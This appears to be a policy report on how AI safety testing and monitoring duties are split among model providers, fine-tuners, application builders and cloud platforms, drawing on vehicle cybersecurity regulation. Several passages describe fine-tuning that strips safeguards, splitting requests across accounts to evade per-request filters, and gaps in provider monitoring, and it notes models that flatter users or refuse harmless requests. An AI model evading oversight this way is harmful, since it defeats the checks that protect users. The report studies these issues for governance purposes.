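Model cards, and the longer system cards that some providers publish, would be a good place for this information. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that providers use such documents to tell downstream developers about risk factors and the circumstances that could lead to harm.

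One important assumption is that the builder's product uses the model the way the provider's tests do. The safety benchmarks in model cards use direct API calls, as Gringras (2026) explains in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, so the tester sends the model a prompt and scores the answer with no application in between. A builder can easily check whether its own product works this way. The clinic's assistant does not, because it adds a system prompt, looks things up in a calendar and may call the model several times for one message. Its builder therefore has to find out whether the benchmark results still hold for the assistant.

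### What the provider can test on the model alone

Some risks, such as help with building a chemical weapon, depend mainly on what the model can do, whichever product it is in. Barrett and colleagues recommend that providers identify reasonably foreseeable misuses and use red teams, testers who act as attackers, to look for dangerous capabilities. A provider can do this once for all its customers and can hire specialists whom a small builder could not afford.

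The provider can also measure general tendencies, such as inventing facts, flattering users or refusing harmless requests. The rates will vary between products, but a model that invents facts in half its answers is a poor choice for almost all of them.

One rule is that each task should go to whoever has the information and ability to do it. Barrett and colleagues' version also counts the opportunity to develop that ability, so a provider could not avoid testing its model on medical emergencies simply by never hiring anyone who knows about medicine.

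### What appears only in the finished system

An application gives the model tools, private data and a particular group of users, and mistakes there have consequences that the provider may not foresee. A model needs access to a calendar before it can book a patient with chest pain for next Thursday when they may need urgent care, and it needs access to medical records before it can show one patient another's.

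The way a user asks for help can matter too. Gringras cites IatroBench, a study that presented the same clinical cases as a patient's question and as a doctor's consultation. All five models it could compare gave the patient less information. A provider that tested its model with doctors' questions might therefore misjudge how the model would respond to the clinic's patients.

An answer that is safe for most people may be unsafe for the person who asked, such as a training plan for a runner with a heart condition. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested models on safety for specific users, and all of them scored much worse than on general safety tests. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 63.8%. Models that did better on safety also tended to be less helpful. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the scores are out of date, but a provider still cannot test for a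 user's heart condition if only the application has that information.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how the failures that matter most depend on a chatbot's use. A maker of aircraft parts may not worry much about hateful language from its chatbot, but a wrong technical answer could be dangerous. For a virtual companion chatbot, hateful language is a greater concern than technical errors. A shop might want its refund chatbot to decline to discuss self-harm at all, while a general safety test would accept a kind and sensible answer.

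Goh and colleagues at GovTech Singapore, a government agency, tried out their approach on two chatbots that were about to go public. They wrote 1,600 test prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. They sent these to each complete chatbot, including its system prompt and filters, and judged only the answers. The two chatbots responded quite differently because of how their developers had set them up. The tests revealed risks in time for the developers to deal with them before release.

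The account of the pilot gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how far the chatbots' results differed from those of the models inside them. Goh and colleagues warn that a poor score does not always mean a product is unsafe, since a login requirement, for example, may keep most attackers out. They worry that if builders test more, model developers could leave safety to them, and they stress that both kinds of test are necessary.

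### Cascading effects between components

Testing components separately can miss problems that arise between them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way components affect one another through their inputs and outputs, so that their effects add up, cancel out or grow.

The main example is a mental-health chatbot that a company offers to its employees. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's AI service classifies the case as a mental-health crisis. The chatbot's server receives a crisis plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match it. The employee was only having a stressful day, but he now has a formal report on file.

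Each component may have done roughly what its maker intended. The database found relevant messages, the classifier was cautious, and the language model followed the plan. A test of the language model would probably have found nothing wrong, because someone else's software had labelled the case as a crisis before the model received it.

Neumann and Singh distinguish this "component cascade" from a "stakeholder cascade", which arises when different companies control the components, such as when several companies add instructions to the same model. The user's personal settings can change the answer further, and when the answer is bad, it is hard to tell what caused it.

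Testing the whole application helps, but Neumann and Singh argue that it has a different weakness. The tester may see that the chatbot overreacts without learning why, and may never try the combination of inputs that triggers the problem. Some components run only under certain conditions, and an AI agent may choose its tools while it works, so the system tested may not be exactly the one a user gets. They suggest tracing data from one component to the next and testing the system in several configurations.

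The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often cascades cause harm, but the libjpeg flaw in Volkswagen's MIB3 unit arose in a similar way, from how the phone program used the library. Written assumptions might have prevented the mistake in the chatbot example. If the classifier's maker had stated that it tested the service on single messages, the builder could have noticed that it was sending weeks of messages. Written assumptions would help less with effects that none of the companies had thought of, so the builder has to test the components together to find those.

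### How well model tests predict results in applications

Gringras measured how much safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, surrounding software that may call the model several times and combine its answers. The experiment covered six leading models from February 2026 and produced 60,112 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, on social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether the model refuses the right requests.

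Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, let the model reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator. In the second, a copy of the model criticised the draft answer, which the model could then revise. The third, map-reduce, split the question into smaller ones, had the model answer each separately, and combined the results.

The table shows the share of safe answers with direct calls, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold:

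| Model | Direct calls | ReAct | With critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks only) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

On average, ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer in every 14. A builder with a simple scaffold could therefore learn something from the provider's results, but one that splits up its questions should be much more careful about relying on them.

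Individual results varied widely around the averages. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6 worse by 16.8 points and Llama 4 better by 18.8. Across all the benchmarks, Opus led Llama by 18 points with direct calls but by only about two under map-reduce. A builder that chose Opus for its direct-call score and then used map-reduce might have gained much less than it expected.

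Part of the change may come from the way the tests measure safety. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. The model then answered without them, and a later step matched its answers to the options. To test the effect of format, Gringras gave five models 220 questions both with and without answer options. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% with options and 53.3% without, and the share of unbiased answers was 94.3% with options and 99.2% without. The two formats were scored by different methods, so these gaps do not prove that the models behaved more safely without options.

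This is another reason for a builder not to rely on a provider's score, since patients do not send the clinic multiple-choice questions. Splitting a message can also cause harm if, for example, one step extracts the appointment request, another looks for a free slot, and neither passes on the remark about chest pain.

The scaffolds in the experiment were basic, without outside search or private data, and the benchmarks consisted of questions, with no dangerous tasks to carry out. The effects could be larger in other settings. Gringras cites Yin and colleagues, who tested AI agents on 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings and found that the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model did. Gringras built much of the testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models tested. With Opus's results excluded, the average drop under map-reduce was still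 5.6 points.

Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, and advises against basing a release decision on a single combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88.

### Too many possible uses

Nobody can list everything that customers might do with a general-purpose model, but an AI provider could list conditions that a use has to meet. WITTENSTEIN did this for SAFERTOS, listing conditions that a device had to meet instead of every device that might run it. The AI provider could also say how it tested the model and for which broad kinds of use.

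Goh and colleagues already group risky advice into legal, financial and medical, and give each chatbot only the tests that suit its purpose. A chatbot that teaches biology, for example, does not have to pass a test that penalises medical content. A provider could publish results for the same groups without knowing about any particular clinic.

In this invented example, the provider has published the conditions of its medical tests, and the builder of the clinic's assistant compares them with its product:

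| Condition in the provider's tests | What the builder finds | How to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model received each message whole | The assistant summarises long messages first | Send the whole message, or test with summaries |
| Users wrote in English | Many patients write in Spanish | Repeat the tests in Spanish, or send those messages to a nurse |
| The system prompt was neutral | The prompt asks the assistant to fill empty slots | Test urgent messages with that line in place |
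| A clinician read each answer before anyone acted on it | The assistant offers appointments by itself | Add a review, or measure how often it makes mistakes without one |

Each yes-or-no condition also doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions have 1,024, and no provider will test them all. But a provider could test a few common combinations and say which ones, so that a builder would know whether its own had been tested.

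A provider might also protect itself by assuming conditions that hardly any product meets, such as an expert checking every answer, so that it could blame the customer for almost any failure. Regulators or large customers could guard against this by asking for tests under the conditions in which people actually use the model.

Even a good list of conditions gives less assurance about a model than about an operating system. A memory protection unit that is present and working properly blocks every forbidden write. A model's test results are rates, so a model that recognised 98% of urgent messages would still miss one in 50, even under exactly the right conditions. ISO/SAE 21434 requires validation of the supplier's claims as well as its assumptions, and for a model, the claims need more of that validation. The clinic's builder should therefore test the finished assistant on a large set of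 urgent messages, even if it finds no gap in the table.

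## When changing a product moves the duties

Many motorhomes start as vans. One company builds the van and gets it approved, and another fits the beds, the fridge and perhaps a touchscreen that controls the heating. If the touchscreen opens a new route into the van's electronics, the van maker's risk assessment no longer matches the finished vehicle.

The fine-tuner in the clinic example does something similar when it trains another company's model on medical text. The provider's test results for the original model may not hold for the new one. UN vehicle experts and the European Commission have both tried to settle when a company that modifies a product takes on duties of its own. Under the UN guidance, the answer depends on evidence about the risk of the change, while under the Commission's it depends mostly on the size of the change.

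### Converted vehicles under Regulation 155

Regulation 155 covers modifications in general terms. Every change that affects the cybersecurity of an approved vehicle type must be reported to the approval authority, which can then accept that the existing approval covers the change or assess it further. UNECE defines a vehicle type partly by the essentials of its electronic architecture and external interfaces, so a new interface could turn a van into a different type. But these provisions are little help to a converter that bought the van from somebody else.

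In February 2026, France proposed criteria for deciding which converted vehicles need a more detailed cybersecurity review, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party adopted guidance in September and sent it to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote in March 2027. The guidance would become part of the interpretation document that accompanies the regulation.

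Under the guidance, a transformation needs a new approval unless the manufacturer provides clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. For the motorhome, that manufacturer would be the converter, who has to apply for a new approval if nobody can say whether the touchscreen is safe.

GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the July text lists what matters in judging a transformation:

- its effect on the original vehicle's architecture
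- the risks from new connections
- its effect on the cybersecurity management system

The converter also has to consider the "intrinsic" risk of the added equipment, meaning the risk the equipment itself brings. Unlike a mattress, a touchscreen with its own mobile connection has some intrinsic risk in any vehicle, because strangers can try to connect to it.

An April draft, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, gave examples of changes relevant to cybersecurity: adding electrical or electronic systems, connecting equipment to an interface inappropriately, and altering the protection of the wiring. Under that draft, the approval authority, rather than the converter, decided whether a transformation was relevant.

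To keep the original approval, the converter has to describe what the new equipment does, list the added components and functions, explain how they connect to the original vehicle, and argue that their intrinsic risk is negligible. The April and May drafts also called for details of any software changes, and the April draft included compliance with the original manufacturer's instructions.

A companion amendment to the regulation itself, also due for a vote in March, would spare converters most of this work for low-risk equipment. Equipment with negligible intrinsic risk would not invalidate the original approval if the converter installed it as the manufacturer specified and it introduced no new risk. Ordinary household or office equipment would not invalidate the approval either if it connected to the vehicle only for power. A May version, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, required negligible-risk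 equipment to connect only through an approved interface, and household equipment to be unmodified and meet regional and national cybersecurity rules. The manufacturer would have to tell the authority which equipment it had left out of the assessment.

For an invented motorhome, the guidance and the amendment would probably have these results:

| Added equipment | Connection to the van | Probable result |
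|---|---|---|
| Unmodified household fridge | Power only | The original approval still holds |
| Lights that come on when a door opens | Reads the door signal through an approved interface | The original approval holds if the converter can show that the risk is negligible |
| Solar panels | Power, but the converter rerouted protected wiring | The converter needs evidence that the wiring is still protected |
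| Touchscreen with a phone app that unlocks the doors | Sends commands over the van's internal network | New approval |

The amount of new equipment hardly matters. The fridge may be the largest thing the converter installs, but a much smaller device could have access to the door locks. The 2026 talks on component approval made a similar distinction between parts that only take power and parts that communicate with the vehicle.

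### What converters know about the original vehicle

A converter needs to know enough about the original vehicle to show that its original approval still holds. The truck maker Scania (2024) requires a cooperation agreement with the bodybuilder, the company that finishes the truck by adding, for example, a crane or a refrigerated box. The agreement follows from EU law on vehicle approval. Scania also issues a certificate for the base vehicle that includes its existing approvals. The bodybuilder therefore has a contract under which it can ask Scania what it may connect and where.

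Companies that convert old petrol cars to electric power may have no such contract. GlobalAutoRegs' *EV/HFCV retrofit systems* (2026) summarises a position paper in which RME argues that these retrofitters have no access to manufacturers' data. RME wants them to be responsible only for the parts they add or modify, and to submit a risk assessment limited to those parts.

Blaming a retrofitter for a flaw the car already had would be unfair. But assessing only the new parts could miss a problem with how they work with the old ones, such as the libjpeg flaw in Volkswagen's infotainment unit.

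Approval also costs money, which is a bigger problem for a workshop that converts forty vans a year than for Volkswagen. The British government addressed this in the Department for Transport's *GB type approval scheme* (2025), its response to a consultation with 30 respondents. Of these, 17 agreed that conversions should need cybersecurity approval if they may affect the base vehicle's security, 2 disagreed, and the rest had no view. The government gave converters until June 2028 to comply, a year longer than companies that build a vehicle in one stage. It also decided to exempt vehicles built in small series or approved individually. Most respondents supported this, often because they thought the risks were minimal and the costs too high for small manufacturers.

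The British rules take size into account through a limit on the number of vehicles, which is at least somewhat related to how many people a flaw could harm.

The adopted guidance contains one other concession that should help small converters. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a converter that needs a new approval can get it from a different authority than the one that approved the van. An Italian workshop, for example, would not have to take its motorhome to a German authority because that authority had approved the van. Three industry associations had asked for this option in early September.

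### The one-third threshold for AI models

In the previous section's terms, the converter has to check whether the original assumptions still hold. The EU's rule for companies that modify AI models works differently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act's rules for these models. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

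A company that modifies a model becomes a model provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute (the number of computing operations) used to train the original model.

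It is not entirely clear how rigid the threshold is. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes a case-by-case assessment in which the Commission generally presumes that a change is significant above one third. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed the threshold, though it adds that each case must be assessed individually. A company that made a small but dangerous change could reasonably think it had no duties as a model provider, but it could not be certain.

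A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data, and the original provider may still have to comply with the rules. The threshold does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that any further training by that provider, including fine-tuning, belongs to the lifecycle of the same model. The provider therefore cannot avoid its duties by heavily retraining the model.

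### A worked example

Suppose the model behind the clinic's assistant took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The medical fine-tuner would become a model provider only if its own training took more than a third of that, or 3 × 10^25 operations.

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. The fine-tuner starts with the same number of parameters, so it would need about a third as much data as the original provider used to reach the threshold. If the provider trained on 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the fine-tuner would need about 10 trillion.

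A medical fine-tune might use 100 million tokens, roughly the text of 750 long books. That would take about 3 × 10^20 operations, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so the fine-tuner would have no duties as a model provider. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's AI Office has indicated that very few downstream developers will have such duties.

The clinic's application builder could therefore receive thorough documentation of the original model under Article 53, but none of the medical version it uses. If the assistant is high-risk, the written agreement between the builder and its suppliers could fill this gap once that part of the Act applies.

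Because the threshold is a fraction of the original compute, it is higher for larger models. Fine-tuning with 10^23 operations would cross the threshold for a small model trained with 2 × 10^23, but would reach only one three-hundredth of the threshold for the clinic's model. Yet Williams and colleagues argue that changing a highly capable model is more likely to create unacceptable risks. The clinic's model is well above the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it is in the group that the Act regulates most strictly, but its threshold is also one of the hardest to cross.

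A fine-tuner may not know how much compute the provider used. Slaughter and May report that the guidelines have fallback thresholds for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate the figure.

### Small changes with large effects

A threshold this high could do harm, because research reviewed by Williams and colleagues suggests that smaller modifications also matter. They cite a 2023 study in which Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless, commonly used datasets could unintentionally weaken the models' safety behaviour. This happened both in open models and in models that customers could fine-tune only through an API.

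The medical fine-tuner might likewise make the model more willing to help with dangerous requests unrelated to medicine while teaching it cardiology. If the fine-tuner tested only the model's medical knowledge, the results could still look excellent. This study does not show that fine-tuning causes a model to miss urgent messages, which is a different kind of failure, but it does give a good reason not to assume that the provider's safety results still hold after fine-tuning.

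Cheap modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues describe work by Davidson and colleagues (2023) on techniques applied after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. Davidson and colleagues measured each improvement by the increase in training compute that would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

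If compute is proportional to cost, 1% of the clinic model's training is 9 × 10^23 operations, or 3% of the threshold. A fivefold increase in the original training would mean 4.5 × 10^26 operations. A company could therefore improve the model's performance on some task as much as an enormous new training run would, and stay far below the line. (These were gains on particular benchmarks, so the model would not be that much better at everything.)

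Some changes have large effects even though they involve no training. In Gringras's experiment, for example, a map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety scores.

The fine-tuning and capability studies date from 2023, and companies have since replaced the models of that time. Providers have also worked to make safeguards more robust, so the effects may be smaller now. A finding that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety also doesn't establish how often it does. Williams and colleagues list how likely different modifications are to increase risk as a question for further research.

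They also found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused harm outside the laboratory. Such harm may be rare, but it is also hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, and journalists tend to report the misuse of an AI product without asking whether somebody had changed its model.

### The case for counting operations

The Commission uses compute to decide which models count as general-purpose, because developers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said companies should find this criterion fairly easy to apply.

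The same reasoning supports a compute threshold for modifications. A fine-tuner can often estimate its compute from its own records, and an authority can check the estimate without testing the model. Experts can spend months assessing whether a modified model is still safe, and they may still disagree.

Many companies and developers also modify models. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosted more than 900,000 of them by early 2025, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues, who give these figures, point out that regulation tends to burden small companies most. No authority could read a safety report on every modified model, and most of those models would probably be harmless.

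The Commission makes a similar argument in its FAQ, that the high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive regulation. This is a good reason to exempt most fine-tuners through some simple rule, but a weaker reason to set the threshold at one third of the original compute, since any rule that exempted almost everybody would be easy to enforce, whatever it measured.

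Compute can also be hard to estimate. Williams and colleagues warn that downstream developers may not be able to assess their own use accurately, and suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as a possible alternative. That would be simpler to count, but it has the same basic problem as compute, because a small dataset can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

The Commission could still change its approach. It says it will look into other criteria, especially ones that smaller companies could use easily. It also says it may consider benchmark results, which would at least measure what a model does, when deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

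### Three ways to regulate modifications

Williams and colleagues compare three approaches to these risks, which governments could combine.

If regulation covered fine-tuners, an authority could step in when a company makes a dangerous modification, and well-meaning fine-tuners would know what to do. The duties could be light, such as registering or adding the changes to the provider's model card, or heavier, such as testing the modified model, repairing its safeguards and reporting incidents.

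The drawback is that thousands of companies, researchers and individuals could come under the rules. Some start-ups might give up, and others might ignore the rules and hope to avoid being caught. A fine-tuner may also be unable to do what the law requires. If it has only API access to the model, it may not find out that it has weakened a safeguard, let alone be able to repair it.

The law could require the model provider to test the effects of likely modifications on its model and to leave a safety margin for them. It could also make the provider vet its customers, monitor fine-tuning, or restrict large modifications. Williams and colleagues give the example of a ban on fine-tuning with more than 10% of the original compute unless the provider carries out additional checks.

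Authorities would have far fewer companies to supervise, and several providers already take some of these steps. But an authority could not act directly against a fine-tuner that made a dangerous change. A provider might set up a subsidiary to train the model on data that the provider was not allowed to use. Cautious providers might also forbid useful modifications or store customers' conversations for longer than necessary. Many of the measures would be impractical for open models because the provider cannot control the copies. Even an API gives the provider incomplete control, since researchers in 2024 fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions without the provider's defences catching it.

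Instead of making new rules, governments could publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies. This is quicker than passing a law, and regulators could try out requirements before making them compulsory. A small fine-tuner could point to the guidance when asking a provider for information. But the fine-tuners who most need the guidance may never read it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance, then ensuring that any regulation of providers covers the risks from modifications. They also say governments should watch for harm and be ready to impose duties on some fine-tuners. This order is reasonable while there is so little evidence of real harm, but that evidence may be slow to emerge if nobody records which products contain modified models. Williams and colleagues suggest that a basic register could improve regulators' understanding,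 and it might be worth introducing one before the other duties.

### A test based on evidence

Williams and colleagues sketch a test for fine-tuners who may need duties. If the original model is already regulated, a fine-tuner has duties when it has intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards significantly, or when it has other reasons to believe that the change could have created unacceptable risks.

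Such reasons could include a warning from the provider, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. Williams and colleagues mention 10% of the regulatory threshold as a possible definition of "large". For the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, that would be 10^24, one thirtieth of what the Commission's rule allows for the clinic's model. The medical fine-tune would fall below even this limit, but compute would be only one of several possible warning signs.

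A fine-tuner that met these conditions would have to register and describe its changes. It would then have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had reduced the risk enough. It could do this by showing that the provider's safety case (the evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough) still holds for the modified version. The UN guidance sets very similar expectations for van converters.

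The main difference is what happens when nobody knows whether the change is safe. This table compares the Commission's threshold, the test from Williams and colleagues, and an imagined AI version of the UN guidance, assuming that the original model is already regulated:

| Change to the clinic's model | One-third threshold | Williams and colleagues | AI version of the UN guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
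| Medical fine-tune, with no safety tests afterwards | No duties as a provider | Probably none, unless there was a warning sign | New assessment |
| The same fine-tune, with good evidence that the safeguards still work | No duties as a provider | Probably none | The original assessment still holds |
| Small fine-tune that knowingly weakens the safeguards | Probably no duties as a provider | Register, and show that the risk is acceptable | New assessment |
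| Further training with 4 × 10^25 operations | Duties as a provider | Register, and show that the risk is acceptable, if the compute or new abilities give cause for concern | New assessment, unless evidence shows that the original one still holds |

The untested medical fine-tune is a difficult case for Williams and colleagues. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuners can weaken safeguards by accident, and a fine-tuner that never tests its model will not know if this has happened. It might then have fewer duties than a more careful competitor that tested its model and found a problem. The provider could partly solve this by warning all its customers that fine-tuning may affect the safeguards, but if that warning counted as a reason for concern, nearly every fine-tuner would have duties.

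The UN approach avoids this problem by putting the burden of proof on whoever makes the change, but it would be harder to apply to models. A converter can check that the fridge's cable carries only power. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model, and nobody can reliably tell from them which behaviours have stayed the same. Because fine-tuning has no obvious equivalent of the power-only connection, the exemption that makes the UN rule bearable for small workshops would cover hardly any of it.

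An easier way to get evidence would be to run the same tests before and after the change. Williams and colleagues recommend that providers supply or suggest benchmarks for modified models. Suppose the provider's test has 1,000 dangerous requests, and the original model refuses 980 while the medical version refuses 940. Failures have tripled from 20 to 60, which gives the fine-tuner a clear reason to investigate. If the medical version refused 975, the difference could easily be due to chance.

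Someone would have to decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable, and the fine-tuner should not decide alone. A provider or regulator could set the limit, require a fuller assessment of any model that exceeds it, and keep a compute threshold for changes so large that the old tests may no longer cover what the model can do. The fine-tuner would pass the test results to the application builder, which would still have to test the finished assistant.

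## Monitoring after release: who can see what

Tests before release find only the problems somebody thought to test for. UN Regulation 155 also requires vehicle manufacturers to watch for attacks once their cars are on the road, partly using data from the cars. AI companies often lack equivalent data. What a model provider can see depends on how its customers access the model, and sometimes it sees none of the conversations.

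### Watching cars on the road

A manufacturer needs processes to detect attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, and to check whether its protection still works against new ones (paragraph 7.2.2.2(g)). Paragraph 7.2.2.4 requires this monitoring to be continual and to include cars after first registration. The manufacturer must also be able to use vehicle data and logs to detect attacks, so following security research is not enough.

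UNECE requires each vehicle type to have measures that detect attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and supply data for analysing an attack afterwards. The regulation's list of threats includes deleting or altering a car's event logs, so the manufacturer also has to consider protecting those logs.

Suppose an infotainment unit records every crash of its phone program, and the manufacturer collects these records. One crash after a driver pairs a new phone probably means nothing. But if the program crashes in thirty cars in a week, each time while copying contact photographs, somebody may be trying out an attack like the one on the MIB3 unit. Neither a single driver nor a supplier without access to the records could notice this pattern.

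The manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including any new attacks, to the approval authority every year (paragraph 7.4). It must also confirm that the protective measures in its vehicles still work. The authority checks this information and can demand improvements.

The duty to monitor continues after production ends because old cars remain exposed to new methods of attack. If a manufacturer stops making a car model in 2034 and the last one is scrapped in 2055, it has to monitor that model for another 21 years. Some of the suppliers may have gone out of business by then.

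The regulation covers only attacks, not ordinary malfunctions. Monitoring must also respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers, "particularly with respect to consent". If many drivers refuse to share their data, the manufacturer could miss the thirty crashes.

### Sharing the work with suppliers

Clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434 describes monitoring as a series of steps, and VDA's responsibility matrix makes both customer and supplier responsible for each one. VDA treats the steps as independent of any development project, so they continue after the project team moves on.

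The supplier and manufacturer first choose which sources to monitor and agree on triggers. For an infotainment unit, the supplier might follow the mailing lists for its Linux software, while the manufacturer uses vehicle logs and workshop reports. A trigger could be any report that names a library in the unit.

When a report meets a trigger, the companies decide whether it is only an event to examine or already an incident. They then look for a weakness in the unit and analyse whether an attacker could exploit it. The supplier can tell whether the unit contains the faulty version of the library. The manufacturer may have to work out whether an attacker could get from the unit to anything important in that car.

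The companies exchange summaries of these findings, as they do with most documents in the matrix. A summary is probably enough to start repairs, but the manufacturer might need more detail to recognise the attack in its own logs.

### When the builder buys from the model provider

An application builder that uses the provider's own API sends every prompt to the provider's computers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated classifiers. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not keep prompts and outputs by default, except those from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which it keeps for 30 days. If its automated systems flag a conversation with any model, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

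Even with complete logs, the provider cannot see everything an application does, because many tools run on the builder's systems. For example, to offer the patient with chest tightness an appointment next Thursday, the model sends a request to use the calendar, and the builder's software carries it out. The provider can see the request and whatever the software sends back to the model, but it cannot check the calendar directly. It also will not learn whether the patient had a heart attack before the appointment.

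The builder can record all prompts, outputs and calendar entries if its contract with the clinic allows this. The clinic sees the appointments and the alerts to nurses, and may later hear what happened to the patient. But it might not see the system prompt or any of the steps between the patient's message and the offer.

### When the builder buys from a cloud company

When a builder gets its model through a cloud company, the model provider may not see the builder's prompts or outputs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock for up to 30 days, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the model, but AWS conducts the review and does not share the content with Anthropic.

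Who can see customers' data has already changed once. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the model came out in June 2026, customers had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. For earlier Claude models, the data had stayed inside AWS. A builder's June record of who could see its patients' messages would now be wrong, even if the builder had not changed its product.

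The rules also differ between models on the same platform. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged for most OpenAI models. Microsoft does not give OpenAI access to prompts for OpenAI models on its Foundry platform. Microsoft's systems look for recurring signs of abuse, and its employees can read a conversation only if those systems have flagged it or it is part of a suspicious pattern.

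Claude on the same Microsoft platform works differently because Anthropic remains the data processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic to review. It quotes a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids the use of Claude through Foundry for this reason.

When the cloud company does the monitoring, it sees the text but may know little about how the model works, and Anthropic, which does know the model, cannot read the conversations. AWS's documentation leaves open whether AWS tells Anthropic about patterns it finds. If AWS does not, somebody who tries the same trick on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own API might look like two unrelated customers.

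### When the provider keeps no data

Some customers have contracts for "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store the prompt or the answer once the model has responded. Automated filters can still check the text while the provider's computers process it, but the provider cannot compare one request with another.

That matters because misuse may show up only across many requests. A person planning a cyberattack could ask twenty harmless-looking questions from five accounts, and a filter that examines each question separately would probably miss the plan. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives this as the reason for requiring 30 days' data retention from Fable 5 onwards. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models on those terms.

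OpenAI and Anthropic have responded with systems that search stored conversations without letting the provider's staff read them. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing. The conversations stay in storage that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with the customer's keys. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity. The customer can then show OpenAI the conversation, for example to appeal against a suspension.

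Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, sends its flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Sending the alert to the customer works well if someone has stolen the customer's password, but badly if the customer is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's limited signal handles misuse by the customer better because OpenAI can still act against them, though it may struggle to tell from a category and a severity score whether the alert was a false alarm.

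A small builder may not qualify for these arrangements, because customers need the provider's approval. Customers that OpenAI approves also become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

### When the customer runs the model

If a builder or clinic downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own computers, the provider sees nothing. The same can be true when the model runs on rented machines. Microsoft offers to put a model on virtual machines that the customer manages, and AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the data retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

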